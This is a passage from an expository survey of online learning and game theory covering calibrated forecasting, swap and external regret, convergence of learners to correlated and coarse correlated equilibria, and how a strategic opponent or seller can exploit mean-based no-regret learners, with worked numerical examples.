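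Hu and Wu use this effect in an efficient algorithm whose expected CDL is of order $\log T/\sqrt T$. Any algorithm incurs at least $1/\sqrt T$ on coin flips, so the rate is optimal up to the logarithm. It is faster than any rate possible for calibration error, but the advantage appears only for large $T$. Ignoring constants, a total of $\sqrt T\ln T$ falls below $T^{0.663}$ after about 40 million days and below the lower bound $T^{0.544}$ after about $10^{46}$ days.

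U-calibration, a weaker criterion that Robert Kleinberg and colleagues introduced in 2023, guarantees low external regret for all users, but not low swap regret. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1/4 chance of rain on every dry day and a 3/4 chance on every rainy day. These forecasts are miscalibrated, but they satisfy U-calibration because every user does at least as well with them as with any constant forecast. A picnic planner who cancels whenever the forecast chance of rain exceeds 10 percent would still cancel on every dry day.

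### Forecasting many things at once

A learner who chooses among $N$ actions with arbitrary losses can also use calibrated forecasts, but she needs forecasts of all $N$ coordinates of the loss vector. The older algorithms rely on a grid, so they need a number of rounds exponential in the dimension $d$ of the forecasts.

*High-Dimensional Calibration from Swap Regret* (Fishelson, Golowich and colleagues, 2025) avoids the grid. It extends the equality between squared calibration error and swap regret to a broad family of losses for which the average outcome is always the best forecast. A forecaster can then run the nested learners of Peng and Rubinstein and of Dagan and colleagues on such a loss. In the resulting algorithm, TreeCal, each learner outputs an average of past outcomes over some stretch of time, and the forecaster draws one of these averages at random. To forecast one of $d$ possible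 outcomes with an error of at most $\varepsilon$ per round, TreeCal needs $d^{O(\log(1/\varepsilon)/\varepsilon^2)}$ rounds, which is polynomial in $d$ for fixed $\varepsilon$.

Fishelson and Mohri reduce this to $d^{O(1/\varepsilon)}$ for forecasting rain in $d$ cities at once, where all earlier bounds were exponential in $d$. Their rule is even simpler, and it is the same for any $d$. With one city, the forecaster every day computes and stores a weighted average of all past outcomes, in which the latest counts 1, the one before it 1/3, the one before that 1/5, and so on. She then draws her forecast from all the stored averages, with the same weights. If the first three days were rainy, dry and rainy, the stored averages are 1, 0.25 and 0.78. On the fourth day she announces 0.78 with probability 0.65, 0.25 with probability 0.22, and 1 with probability 0.13.

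The number of rounds is still exponential in $1/\varepsilon$, and some such dependence is unavoidable. Fishelson and colleagues prove that for some constant $c>0$, no forecaster can guarantee an error below $\varepsilon$ within $\exp(c\min\{d^{1/14},\varepsilon^{-1/6}\})$ rounds. If one could, a learner could best respond to its forecasts of the losses and get low swap regret in fewer rounds than the lower bound for swap regret allows.

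## Equilibria reached by players with low regret

Suppose several players each choose an action in every round, and the loss of an action depends on what the others choose. If every player has no regret, the record of their joint play approaches an equilibrium, even if the players don't know each other's losses. The kind of regret determines which kind of equilibrium it approaches.

### Correlated and coarse correlated equilibrium

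In a Nash equilibrium, the players randomize independently, and none can lower its expected loss by changing only its own distribution. Correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, removes the independence requirement. Foster and Vohra (1997), in *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium*, explain it with an umpire who draws a combination of actions from a publicly known distribution and tells each player only its own action. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by departing from its recommendation while the others follow theirs. A player may use whatever its recommendation reveals about the other players, so the possible departures are the replacement rules of swap regret.

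In a coarse correlated equilibrium, a player has to decide before hearing its recommendation whether to follow it or to commit to one fixed action. Let $c_i(a)$ be player $i$'s loss when the players choose the combination $a$, and let $c_i(k,a_{-i})$ be its loss if it plays $k$ while the others stick to $a$. A joint distribution $z$ is a coarse correlated equilibrium if, for every player $i$ and action $k$,

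$$\sum_a z(a)\,\bigl[c_i(a)-c_i(k,a_{-i})\bigr]\le 0.$$

It is a correlated equilibrium if, for every player $i$ and every pair of actions $j$ and $k$,

$$\sum_{a:\,a_i=j} z(a)\,\bigl[c_i(a)-c_i(k,a_{-i})\bigr]\le 0.$$

Adding up the second condition over all $j$ gives the first, so every correlated equilibrium is also a coarse correlated equilibrium. Nash equilibria are the correlated equilibria in which the players' actions are independent. If no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating, the distribution is an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium of the corresponding kind.

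### Why low regret leads to equilibrium

Let $z_T(a)$ be the fraction of the first $T$ rounds in which the players chose the combination $a$, and let $a_t$ be their choice in round $t$. Player $i$'s external regret per round against action $k$ is

$$\frac1T\sum_{t}\bigl[c_i(a_t)-c_i(k,a_{t,-i})\bigr]=\sum_a z_T(a)\,\bigl[c_i(a)-c_i(k,a_{-i})\bigr],$$

since rounds with the same combination contribute the same amount. The right side is the left side of the condition for a coarse correlated equilibrium. If every player's external regret per round is at most $\varepsilon$, the record $z_T$ is therefore an $\varepsilon$-coarse correlated equilibrium. As $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, every limit point of the records satisfies the condition exactly, so the distance from $z_T$ to the set of coarse correlated equilibria goes to zero.

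If the sums include only the rounds in which player $i$ chose $j$, the same equation turns internal regret into the condition for a correlated equilibrium. Hart and Mas-Colell add the converse, that the record approaches the set of correlated equilibria only if every player's internal regrets vanish. Perchet notes that the argument also proves that both kinds of equilibrium exist, since algorithms with no regret exist.

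The regret bounds limit how far play can be from an exact equilibrium. For bounds that use the players' probabilities instead of the actions they drew, the record of play is the average over rounds of the product of the players' distributions. With 10 actions each and 10,000 rounds, players who use Hedge reach a 0.011-coarse correlated equilibrium, and players who each run 10 copies of it reach a 0.034-correlated equilibrium. In two-player games with a very large number $N$ of actions, the nested learners of Peng and Rubinstein reach an $\varepsilon$-correlated equilibrium, and for fixed $\varepsilon$ the number of rounds they need grows only as a power of $\log N$. No earlier method in which each player learns from its own losses had achieved this.

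The theorem is about the record of play, which may keep moving within or around the set of correlated equilibria without settling on one. Under Hart and Mas-Colell's regret matching, the record either converges to a Nash equilibrium without randomization or is outside the set infinitely often, because if it stayed inside, all regrets would be zero and nobody would change actions again.

Even if the record settles, the limit needn't be a Nash equilibrium. Hart and Mas-Colell give two reasons for not expecting one. First, all the players observe the same history, which coordinates their actions. Second, correlated equilibria are solutions to linear inequalities, whereas Nash equilibria are fixed points, which a simple adaptive rule can't be expected to find in every game.

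Two-player zero-sum games are a partial exception. Let $v$ be the value of the game, the smallest expected loss that player 1 can guarantee. For any overall frequencies of player 2's actions, some fixed action of player 1 would have lost at most $v$ on average. If player 1 has no external regret, player 1 therefore loses at most $v$ on average in the long run. By the same argument, if player 2 has no external regret, player 1 loses at least $v$. When both conditions hold, player 1's long-run average loss is $v$, and each player's overall frequencies approach an optimal strategy.

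The joint record can still be far from a Nash equilibrium. Suppose two players of rock-paper-scissors tie in every round, cycling through rock, paper and scissors. Each plays every action a third of the time, as in the Nash equilibrium, and no constant action would have won more often than it lost, so neither player has external regret. But a player who replaced rock with paper, paper with scissors and scissors with rock would have won every round, so the record is not a correlated equilibrium.

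### The game of Chicken

In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can yield or dare. The table lists the row player's payoff first, then the column player's. All games in the rest of this section use payoffs, so higher numbers are better.

| | Yield | Dare |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Dare | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the umpire gives probability 1/3 to each outcome except the crash. Each driver then earns $(6+2+7)/3=5$ on average, and neither has a reason to disobey:

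- A driver told to dare knows that the other was told to yield. Daring earns 7 and yielding would earn 6.
- A driver told to yield knows that the other is equally likely to yield or dare. Yielding earns $(6+2)/2=4$ on average, and daring would earn $(7+0)/2=3.5$.

This is a correlated equilibrium, and its total payoff of 10 is higher than any lottery over Nash equilibria can give. In the two Nash equilibria without randomization, one driver dares and the other yields, for a total of 9. In the third, each driver yields with probability 2/3 and has an expected payoff of 14/3, for a total of about 9.3. The umpire can raise the total to 10.5 by having both drivers yield half of the time and giving each of the two unequal outcomes probability 1/4. If both yielded more often than that, a driver told to yield would gain by daring.

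Learners don't need an umpire to produce this distribution. The drivers can do it by cycling through the three outcomes, and neither then has internal regret. If they both yielded in every round, each would earn 6 per round but would have a regret of 1 per round for not having dared.

In Chicken, the coarse correlated equilibria are the same as the correlated equilibria. Committing to "dare" changes only the rounds in which a driver would have yielded, so it has the same effect as replacing "yield" with "dare". The same holds in any game where each player has only two actions.

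### A dominated action that external regret permits

With more actions, a coarse correlated equilibrium can consist entirely of strictly dominated actions, each of which is worse than some other action whatever the other players do. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk (2012), in *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play*, construct a game in which players can choose only such actions and still have no external regret.

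Two players want to choose the same option, A or B, and earn 1 each if they do. Each option also has an inferior version, A⁻ or B⁻, which counts as the same choice but costs the player who uses it 0.2. These are the row player's payoffs:

| Row's action | Column plays A or A⁻ | Column plays B or B⁻ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| A⁻ | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| B⁻ | −0.2 | 0.8 |

Suppose both players alternate between A⁻ and B⁻, always matching. Each earns 0.8 per round. Any constant action would have matched the other player half the time and earned at most 0.5, so the record of play is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It would remain one for any penalty up to 0.5. A player who replaced A⁻ with A and B⁻ with B would have matched just as often and saved 0.2 per round, so each player's swap regret is 0.2 per round.

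Correlated equilibria exclude strictly dominated actions. If $j$ is worse than $k$ by at least $\delta$ whatever the other players do, a player who chose $j$ in $n$ rounds has internal regret of at least $\delta n$. If the player's average internal regret goes to zero, the fraction of rounds with $j$ must therefore go to zero too. The argument still works if only a mixture of actions dominates $j$, because at least one action in that mixture would have been better on average in those rounds.

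Players who use Hedge would not keep alternating between A⁻ and B⁻, because A does better than A⁻ in every round and its weight relative to A⁻ grows exponentially. But having no external regret doesn't rule out this alternation. *Equilibria under Dynamic Benchmark Consistency in Non-Stationary Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) shows that policies with no external regret can produce any coarse correlated equilibrium. For instance, both players can follow a script that matches the equilibrium's frequencies and switch permanently to Hedge if the other departs from it. Each then has no external regret against any opponent, yet if the script alternates between A⁻ and B⁻, they play only dominated actions as long as both follow it.

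Once players discard their dominated actions, other actions may become dominated in the remaining game, and so on. An exact correlated equilibrium, where swap regret is zero, excludes all of these iteratively dominated actions, but small positive swap regret may not. Wang, Kong and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Rationalizable Equilibria in Multiplayer Games*, cite a result by Wu and others that an $\varepsilon$-correlated equilibrium can consist entirely of iteratively dominated actions unless $\varepsilon$ is exponentially small in the number of actions. With 20 actions, ignoring constants, $\varepsilon$ would have to be about one in a million. The bound for $N$ copies of Hedge guarantees an $\varepsilon$ that small only after about $3\times10^{13}$ rounds.

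Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by first finding a single combination of actions that survives the elimination. They start with arbitrary actions and repeatedly let every player best respond to the others. A best response to actions that survive $l$ rounds of elimination survives at least $l+1$ rounds, so the process eventually reaches actions that survive every round. Their full algorithm uses this step to find approximate equilibria without iteratively dominated actions. It needs a number of samples polynomial in the number of players, the number of actions and the required precision.

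### Calibrated forecasts and best responses

In Foster and Vohra's model, two players each forecast the other's next action and play a best response to the forecast. Their first theorem is that if both players' forecasts are calibrated, the record of play approaches the set of correlated equilibria.

The proof uses the fact that in every round where player 1 chose some action $x$, the forecast was a distribution to which $x$ is a best response. Linear inequalities define the set of such distributions, so it is convex and contains the average of those forecasts. Calibration ensures that the opponent's actual frequencies in those rounds are close to that average. In the limit, $x$ is therefore a best response to what the opponent did when player 1 chose $x$, as a correlated equilibrium requires. With more than two players, each must forecast the joint actions of all the others.

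The theorem requires each player to break ties in a fixed way, so that the same forecast always leads to the same action. Foster and Vohra show why with matching pennies, in which the row player wins 1 from the column player if both show the same side of a coin and loses 1 otherwise. Both players always forecast heads with probability 1/2, which makes heads and tails equally good. Suppose they both break the tie by playing heads in even rounds and tails in odd ones. Each side comes up half the time, so the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. But the row player wins every round, and the column player could have won every round by swapping heads and tails. The column player could also have broken even by always playing the same side, so the record of play isn't even a coarse correlated equilibrium. This happens because the players break ties according to whether the round is odd or even, which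 the forecasts don't take into account.

Foster and Vohra's second theorem is a converse, which states that calibrated players can reach every correlated equilibrium of almost every game. For example, suppose the drivers in Chicken repeat a cycle of three rounds in which both yield, then only the row player dares, then only the column player dares. A driver who is about to yield forecasts that the other will yield with probability 1/2, and a driver who is about to dare forecasts that the other will certainly yield. Both forecasts are calibrated on this sequence, and each action is the best response to its forecast. The forecasts don't need to be random here because they only have to be calibrated against this one opponent.

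This construction fails if two different recommendations lead to the same forecast, since a fixed tie-breaking rule can't produce both actions. In almost every game, the players can avoid the problem by shifting each forecast slightly towards distributions for which the intended action is the only best response. If the shifts shrink over time, the forecasts remain calibrated. "Almost every" means that the exceptional games have zero volume in the space of all possible payoffs. Foster and Vohra give an exception. The row player chooses A, B or C, and the column player chooses 1, 2 or 3. The row player earns 2 whenever the column player chooses 1. Otherwise it earns 1 with C and nothing with A or B. These are the column player's payoffs:

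| Row's action | Column plays 1 | Column plays 2 | Column plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In one correlated equilibrium, the column player chooses 1, the row player chooses A or B with equal probability, and both earn 2. But A and B are best responses only if the row player forecasts that the column player will certainly play 1. With a fixed tie-breaking rule, the row player would always choose the same action in response to that forecast, and the column player would then do better with 2 or 3. The only equilibrium that calibrated players can reach is (C, 2), where each earns 1.

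The second theorem also implies that calibration alone can't guarantee a Nash equilibrium, even if the record converges. Foster and Vohra see correlated equilibrium as the natural prediction for Bayesian players. By Dawid's theorem, a Bayesian is certain of being calibrated. If the players share a common prior, each expects the others to be calibrated too, and therefore expects play to approach a correlated equilibrium.

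*Logical Inductors Converge to Correlated Equilibria (Kinda)* adapts the proof to logical inductors, algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about what other programs will do. The argument requires players of similar strength. In matching pennies, a much stronger inductor might simulate its opponent closely enough to work out which action the opponent will value most. The opponent would then no longer be protected against having its choices predicted.

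### Shapley's game and fictitious play

In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, players also best respond to forecasts, but each forecast is just the overall frequencies of the opponent's past actions. Julia Robinson proved in the same year that it converges to a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. In 1964 Lloyd Shapley found a game with three actions per player in which it doesn't. Foster and Vohra show that in Shapley's game it doesn't even converge to a correlated equilibrium.

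Each player picks 1, 2 or 3. The row player earns 1 if the numbers are equal. The column player earns 1 if its number comes right after the row player's, with 1 coming after 3. Under fictitious play, the players move through the pairs (1,1), (1,2), (2,2), (2,3), (3,3), (3,1) and back to (1,1), staying longer at each pair than at the one before. The only correlated equilibrium that uses just these six pairs gives each of them probability 1/6. Both players choose each number a third of the time in that equilibrium, but their frequencies under fictitious play never come close to that.

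The forecasts of fictitious play aren't calibrated, because the opponent can play one action for hundreds of rounds in a row while the forecast probability of that action rises only gradually. Players with calibrated forecasts can reach the equilibrium on the six pairs and earn 1/2 each, compared with 1/3 in the only Nash equilibrium.

Fictitious play can approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria without approaching the stricter set of correlated equilibria. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk prove that a continuous-time version has no external regret, and *Payoff Performance of Fictitious Play* (2013) likewise concludes that its record of play approaches the coarse set. In Shapley's game, almost all of its paths cycle forever, so they satisfy only the coarse condition. Many algorithms with no external regret behave similarly. When a player's largest regret is small, any action with positive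 regret is nearly a best response to the frequencies of the opponent's past actions, so an algorithm that chooses only such actions comes to resemble fictitious play. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk show that in Shapley's game the players' frequencies under these algorithms either converge to the Nash equilibrium or approach the same cycle.

In discrete time, fictitious play can do even worse. Suppose two players each choose L or R and earn nothing unless their choices match. If both choose L, they earn 1 and $\sqrt2$ respectively, and if both choose R, they earn $\sqrt2$ and 1. If they start with different actions, they always switch at the same time, so they never match and never earn anything, although a constant action would have earned each of them at least 0.58 per round.

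### Convergence without forecasts

Foster and Vohra's players must make calibrated forecasts and play exact best responses to them. Hart and Mas-Colell showed that neither is necessary. Under their rule, regret matching, a player may switch to any action that looks better, even if it isn't the best. They proved that if all players follow this rule, the frequencies of their joint actions approach the set of correlated equilibria with probability one. Each player needs to know the history of play and its own payoffs, but not the other players' payoffs. With ten players and three actions each, a player keeps track of six regrets, whereas a forecast of the others' joint actions would need probabilities for $3^9=19{,}683$ combinations.

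An opponent who punishes a player's last action can keep the regrets of this simple rule from vanishing. The theorem still holds because other players who use regret matching don't react that way. Their switching probabilities depend on their own last action and on average regrets, which a single round hardly changes late in the game. Hart and Mas-Colell therefore analyse blocks of rounds that are long but still short compared with the game so far. Within a block, each player's actions follow a random walk with almost constant probabilities, and the walks are nearly independent. On average, the player behaves much like the stationary version of the procedure, whose internal regret vanishes against any opponent.

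The chance of repeating the last action is essential. Suppose the players in a coordination game with two actions start with different ones. If each switched whenever the other action had positive regret, they would switch simultaneously in every round and never coordinate, and the record would not approach a correlated equilibrium. Under regret matching, one of them eventually repeats an action while the other switches.

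If the players make occasional mistakes, choosing at random with a small probability $\delta$ in every round, the record approaches the set of correlated $\varepsilon$-equilibria, where $\varepsilon$ goes to zero with $\delta$. Hart and Mas-Colell also describe a variant for players who don't know the game and see only their own payoffs. A player estimates what action $k$ would have earned in the rounds when it played $j$ by using the payoffs from the rounds when it played $k$. It weights each payoff by the probability it gave to $j$ in that round divided by the probability it gave to $k$.

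## How a strategic opponent can exploit a learner

When every player learns with no swap regret, their joint play approaches a correlated equilibrium. But one player may know the other's algorithm and plan its actions for all $T$ rounds, accepting poor results early to influence what the learner does later. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) studies how much such an opponent can earn. Against many standard algorithms with no external regret, the opponent can sometimes do much better than with any fixed strategy, but it can't against a learner with no swap regret. The numbers here are again payoffs, not losses.

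The benchmark is the Stackelberg value $V$, the most the opponent can earn per round by committing to one mixed strategy to which the learner best responds. If the learner has several best responses, the definition assumes that it picks the one the opponent prefers.

The opponent can earn nearly $V$ against any learner with no external regret by playing its Stackelberg strategy in every round. The learner then faces the same expected payoffs each time, so it must best respond in almost all rounds. If several responses tie for best, the opponent can break the tie by mixing in a little of another strategy that makes the desired response strictly better. Deng and colleagues prove that such a strategy exists if no mixture of the learner's other actions is at least as good as the desired one whatever the opponent plays.

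### Mean-based learners

*Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) calls an algorithm mean-based if it almost never plays an action that would have earned clearly less so far than the best action. Let $\sigma_t(i)$ be the total payoff that action $i$ would have earned in the first $t$ rounds. The algorithm is $\gamma$-mean-based if, whenever $\sigma_t(i)<\sigma_t(j)-\gamma T$ for some action $j$, it plays $i$ in round $t$ with probability at most $\gamma$. It is mean-based if this holds for some $\gamma$ that goes to zero as the number of rounds $T$ grows.

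Hedge is mean-based. With three actions and 10,000 rounds, for example, it gives less than 1.2 percent probability to an action whose total loss is 150 higher than the best action's. Common versions of Exp3 and follow the perturbed leader are also mean-based. Follow the perturbed leader adds random noise to the records and plays the action with the highest total.

This makes the learner predictable. Its next action depends almost entirely on the $N$ totals, which the opponent can calculate in advance for any plan. The opponent can give an action a good or bad record early in the game and then profit during the many rounds it takes for the ranking to change.

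### A game that rewards the opponent for planning ahead

Deng and colleagues construct a game in which this works. The table gives the opponent's payoff first, then the learner's. The payoff of 0.1 stands for any small positive number.

| Opponent's action | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Mid | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

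The opponent wants to play Bottom while the learner plays Right, but the learner's best response to Bottom is Mid. Suppose the opponent commits to playing Top with probability $p$. If $p$ is below 1/2, the learner plays Mid and the opponent earns −2. If $p$ is between 1/2 and 10/11, the learner plays Right and the opponent earns $2-4p$, which is at most 0. If $p$ is above 10/11, the learner plays Left and the opponent earns 0. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

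With 10,000 rounds, the opponent does better by playing Top for the first half and Bottom for the second. The next table assumes a simplified mean-based learner that always plays the action with the highest total.

| Rounds | Opponent plays | Learner plays | Total for Left, Mid, Right at the end | Opponent earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5,000 | Top | Left | 500, −5,000, 0 | 0 |
| 5,001 to 5,500 | Bottom | Left | 0, −4,500, 0 | 0 |
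| 5,501 to 10,000 | Bottom | Right | −4,500, 0, 0 | 9,000 |

Mid does so badly in the first half that its total payoff needs the whole second half to recover. Meanwhile the learner plays Right for 4,500 rounds, and the opponent earns 0.9 per round on average. Hedge changes its probabilities more gradually. When it uses the learning rate that minimizes its regret bound for 10,000 rounds, the opponent earns about 7,850, or nearly 0.8 per round.

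The simplified learner earns 0 in total, and no constant action would have earned more, so its external regret is 0. But replacing Right with Mid would have gained 1 in each of 4,500 rounds, so its swap regret is 4,500. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) explains why a learner with no swap regret is not exploited this way. Such a learner keeps a separate record of the rounds in which it plays Right. The opponent plays Bottom in almost all of those rounds, and Mid is better than Right against Bottom, so the learner soon switches to Mid.

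Deng and colleagues look for the best plan against a mean-based learner in other games by treating the $N$ totals as the coordinates of a point. Each action of the opponent moves the point in a fixed direction, and the region the point is in determines the learner's response. The best plan that doesn't react to the learner's random draws is the path with the highest average payoff. Nobody knows how to compute this path in general, even with unlimited time. Deng and colleagues conjecture that it is always enough to consider paths that either have at most $N$ steps or repeat a sequence of at most $N$ steps, possibly on a growing scale.

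### A seller and a learning buyer

Braverman and colleagues had earlier found the same weakness in auctions. They cite an empirical study of Bing's advertising auctions, in which most advertisers' bids were consistent with no-regret learning. In their model, a seller offers one item per round to a single buyer, whose value for it varies randomly between rounds. The buyer knows its current value and runs a separate copy of a mean-based algorithm for each possible value.

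In one example, the buyer's value for the item is 1/4 in half of the rounds, 1/2 in a quarter and 1 in the remaining quarter. A seller with a fixed price earns at most 1/4 per round, since the item always sells at 1/4, half the time at 1/2 and a quarter of the time at 1. The seller can earn more by accepting only bids of 0, which win nothing and cost nothing, and bids of 1, which win the item for free in the first half of the game and at a price of 1 in the second half.

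| Buyer's value | Total from always bidding 1, after $T/2$ rounds | The same total after $T$ rounds | When the buyer stops bidding 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | $T/8$ | $-T/4$ | Round $2T/3$ |
| 1/2 | $T/4$ | 0 | Never |
| 1 | $T/2$ | $T/2$ | Never |

Bidding 1 did well in the free rounds, so the buyer keeps bidding 1 long after the price has risen above its value. Between rounds $T/2$ and $2T/3$, the item always sells at a price of 1, and the seller earns $T/6$. After that it sells half the time, which adds another $T/6$. The total revenue is $T/3$ instead of $T/4$.

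By offering more bids, each with its own free and expensive periods, the seller can earn arbitrarily close to the buyer's average value, which is 1/2 per round here, leaving the buyer with almost nothing. The same auction works for every distribution of values, so the seller doesn't need to know the buyer's distribution. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to several mean-based buyers.

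This scheme depends on the buyer bidding above its value. If the buyer never considers such bids, the seller's best auction charges winners their own bid and lowers the minimum accepted bid over time. In the example, a simple auction of this kind earns $7T/24$, still more than $T/4$. For other distributions, the seller's advantage over a fixed price can be arbitrarily large, but its revenue can also fall arbitrarily far below the buyer's full value.

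Braverman and colleagues argue that a buyer that keeps overpaying isn't necessarily irrational, because it can't tell whether the high prices are permanent or an anomaly. When to stop seems obvious only to a reader who knows how the example continues. They also give an algorithm that protects the buyer by ensuring that, for each value, it has no regret against any fixed bid or against bidding as it would have with any lower value. In the example, a buyer with value 1/2 ends with no net gain. If it had copied its own bids for value 1/4 and stopped at round $2T/3$, it would have gained an average of 1/6 per round. Against the improved algorithm, the seller can't earn more per round than with the best fixed price, apart from a vanishing amount.

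### Why no swap regret caps the opponent's payoff

Deng and colleagues prove that an opponent of a learner with no swap regret earns at most $V$ per round, up to a vanishing term. The following version of the proof is Hartline's. Let $u_O$ and $u_L$ be the payoffs of the opponent and the learner. For each action $b$ of the learner, let $\beta_b$ be the fraction of rounds in which it plays $b$, and let $\alpha^b$ be the frequencies of the opponent's actions in those rounds. The learner's average regret in those rounds is

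$$\rho_b=\max_{b'}u_L(\alpha^b,b')-u_L(\alpha^b,b),$$

and its swap regret per round is $r=\sum_b\beta_b\rho_b$. The opponent's average payoff is $\sum_b\beta_b\,u_O(\alpha^b,b)$.

Suppose first that $r=0$. Then every action $b$ that the learner plays is a best response to $\alpha^b$. The opponent could therefore have committed to $\alpha^b$ and received $b$ in response, so $u_O(\alpha^b,b)\le V$ by the definition of the Stackelberg value. The opponent's average payoff is a weighted average of these values, so it is also at most $V$.

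If $r$ is positive, let $V_b(\rho)$ be the most the opponent can earn from a mixed strategy to which $b$ is within $\rho$ of a best response. This is the solution of a linear program in which $\rho$ appears only as the limit in the constraints, so it is piecewise linear in $\rho$ wherever such a strategy exists. It is at most $V$ at $\rho=0$. For every finite game there is therefore a constant $C$ with $V_b(\rho)\le V+C\rho$ for all $b$ and $\rho$, and

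$$\sum_b\beta_b\,u_O(\alpha^b,b)\;\le\;\sum_b\beta_b\,(V+C\rho_b)\;=\;V+Cr.$$

Since $r$ goes to zero, so does the opponent's advantage. This holds even if the opponent adapts to everything the learner has done, because the proof uses only the record of play.

In the game with Left, Mid and Right, $C=2$. Right is within $\rho$ of a best response only if $1-2p\le\rho$, and the opponent then earns $2-4p\le2\rho$. The simplified mean-based learner had a swap regret of 0.45 per round, and the opponent earned 0.9 per round, which equals the upper bound. If the learner instead runs three copies of Hedge under Blum and Mansour's reduction, its swap regret over 10,000 rounds is at most 257. This figure includes a factor of 2 because payoffs range from −1 to 1. The opponent then earns at most about 0.05 per round, compared with nearly 0.8 against ordinary Hedge.

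No external regret gives the same protection in constant-sum games, where the opponent can gain only what the learner loses. It also protects a learner with just two actions, because it then implies no swap regret. As in Chicken, playing one action throughout has the same effect as replacing the other action with it, and the gain from exchanging the two actions is the sum of the gains from the two replacements. The game of Deng and colleagues therefore needs a third action for the learner.

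### High swap regret always leaves an opening

No swap regret is also necessary for the protection to hold in every game. In *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games*, Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022) show that if an algorithm has swap regret $R$ on some sequence of $T$ payoff vectors $r^1,\dots,r^T$, there is a game in which an opponent can earn at least $R/2$ more than $VT$ against it.

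Let $F$ be the replacement rule that would have gained $R$ on this sequence. The opponent gets one action for every round of the sequence. If it plays action $t$ and the learner plays $j$, the payoffs are

$$u_L(t,j)=r^t_j,\qquad u_O(t,j)=\tfrac12\bigl(r^t_{F(j)}-r^t_j\bigr).$$

The opponent thus earns half of what the learner would have gained by applying $F$. If it plays its actions in order, the learner faces the bad sequence and responds as before, so the opponent earns $R/2$ in total. The Stackelberg value, which is the most the opponent can earn by committing to a fixed mixed strategy, is at most 0, because if $j$ is a best response to that strategy, replacing $j$ with $F(j)$ can't raise the learner's expected payoff.

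Mansour and colleagues give the opponent $2^N$ actions, one for each way of assigning a payoff of 1 or −1 to each of the learner's $N$ actions, so the game doesn't change as $T$ grows, as it would if the opponent had $T$ actions. Every payoff vector with entries between −1 and 1 is a weighted average of the vectors these actions produce, so the opponent can use mixed strategies to reproduce any payoff sequence that causes high swap regret. Therefore, if an algorithm's worst-case swap regret per round doesn't vanish, there is one fixed game in which the opponent's advantage over $V$ is proportional to $T$ for infinitely many $T$.

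For the plan against the simplified learner, $F$ replaces Right with Mid. The construction gives the opponent −0.5 for Top and 0.5 for Bottom when the learner plays Right, and 0 otherwise. These payoffs follow the same pattern as in the original game, except that Mid no longer hurts the opponent. Over the 10,000 rounds, the opponent earns 2,250, half of the swap regret.

High swap regret matters when the learner doesn't know what its opponent wants, because some possible opponent would gain from it. The theorem doesn't imply that high swap regret hurts the learner in any particular game.

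### Protection can arrive slowly

The constant $C$ can be very large. In Hartline's example, the opponent earns 1 if it plays Up and the learner plays Left, and the learner earns a small amount $\varepsilon$ if the opponent plays Up and the learner plays Right. All other payoffs are 0. If the opponent commits to playing Up with any positive probability, the learner plays Right, so the Stackelberg value is 0. But the learner gives up only $\varepsilon$ by playing Left against Up, and the opponent then earns 1, so $C=1/\varepsilon$.

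Suppose $\varepsilon=0.01$ and the learner uses Hedge, which is enough here because it has only two actions. Over 10,000 rounds, with the learning rate set for that horizon, an opponent that always plays Up earns about 2,560, roughly a quarter of the maximum. The learner's regret is only about 26, well below the bound of 59.

In this game the learner could multiply its payoffs by 100 before running Hedge, but that wouldn't help if the game also had outcomes with large stakes. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2025), in *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, point out that swap regret depends on the scale of the learner's payoffs, while the opponent's gain doesn't. They instead measure how far the joint frequencies of play are from the nearest frequencies with zero swap regret. In Hartline's example, this distance is about 0.3 after the 10,000 rounds, and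 it would be the same for those frequencies however small $\varepsilon$ was.

If the distance never exceeds $\delta$, an opponent with payoffs between −1 and 1 gains at most $\sqrt{mn}\,\delta$ per round over $V$, where the two players have $m$ and $n$ actions. Conversely, if no such opponent can gain more than $\delta$, the distance is at most $\delta$. The factor $\sqrt{mn}$ comes only from how the theorem bounds the opponent's payoffs.

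### Bayesian and sequential games

In a Bayesian game, the learner has private information, called its type, such as the buyer's value for the item. Mansour and colleagues show that running a separate no-swap-regret algorithm for each type doesn't protect the learner. In the auction with bids 0 and 1, the buyer has no external regret for either value. Because there are only two bids, it has no swap regret either. The seller still earns 1/3 per round, more than its Stackelberg value of 1/4.

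A strategy in such a game is a plan that assigns a distribution over actions to every type. Replacement rules are harder to define for plans, because the same plan can be written as a mixture of pure plans in several ways. Suppose a buyer with two possible values bids high with probability 1/2 at each value. The buyer could do this by bidding high at both values half of the time and low at both otherwise, or by picking one of the two values at random and bidding high only at that value. A rule that replaces pure plans can give different results for these two mixtures. The same difficulty arises in sequential games such as poker.

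Mansour and colleagues consider two standards. Linear swap regret avoids the difficulty because a linear rule gives the same result however a plan is described. Having no linear swap regret is necessary for a learner to be safe from exploitation, but not sufficient. Polytope swap regret allows any replacement of pure plans, but is calculated using the description of the learner's plan in each round that makes the regret smallest. Having no polytope swap regret is sufficient for safety, but they left open whether it is necessary.

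Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found a condition between these two that is both necessary and sufficient. They combine the plans $x_t$ of the learner and $y_t$ of the opponent into the average

$$\varphi=\frac1T\sum_t x_t\otimes y_t,$$

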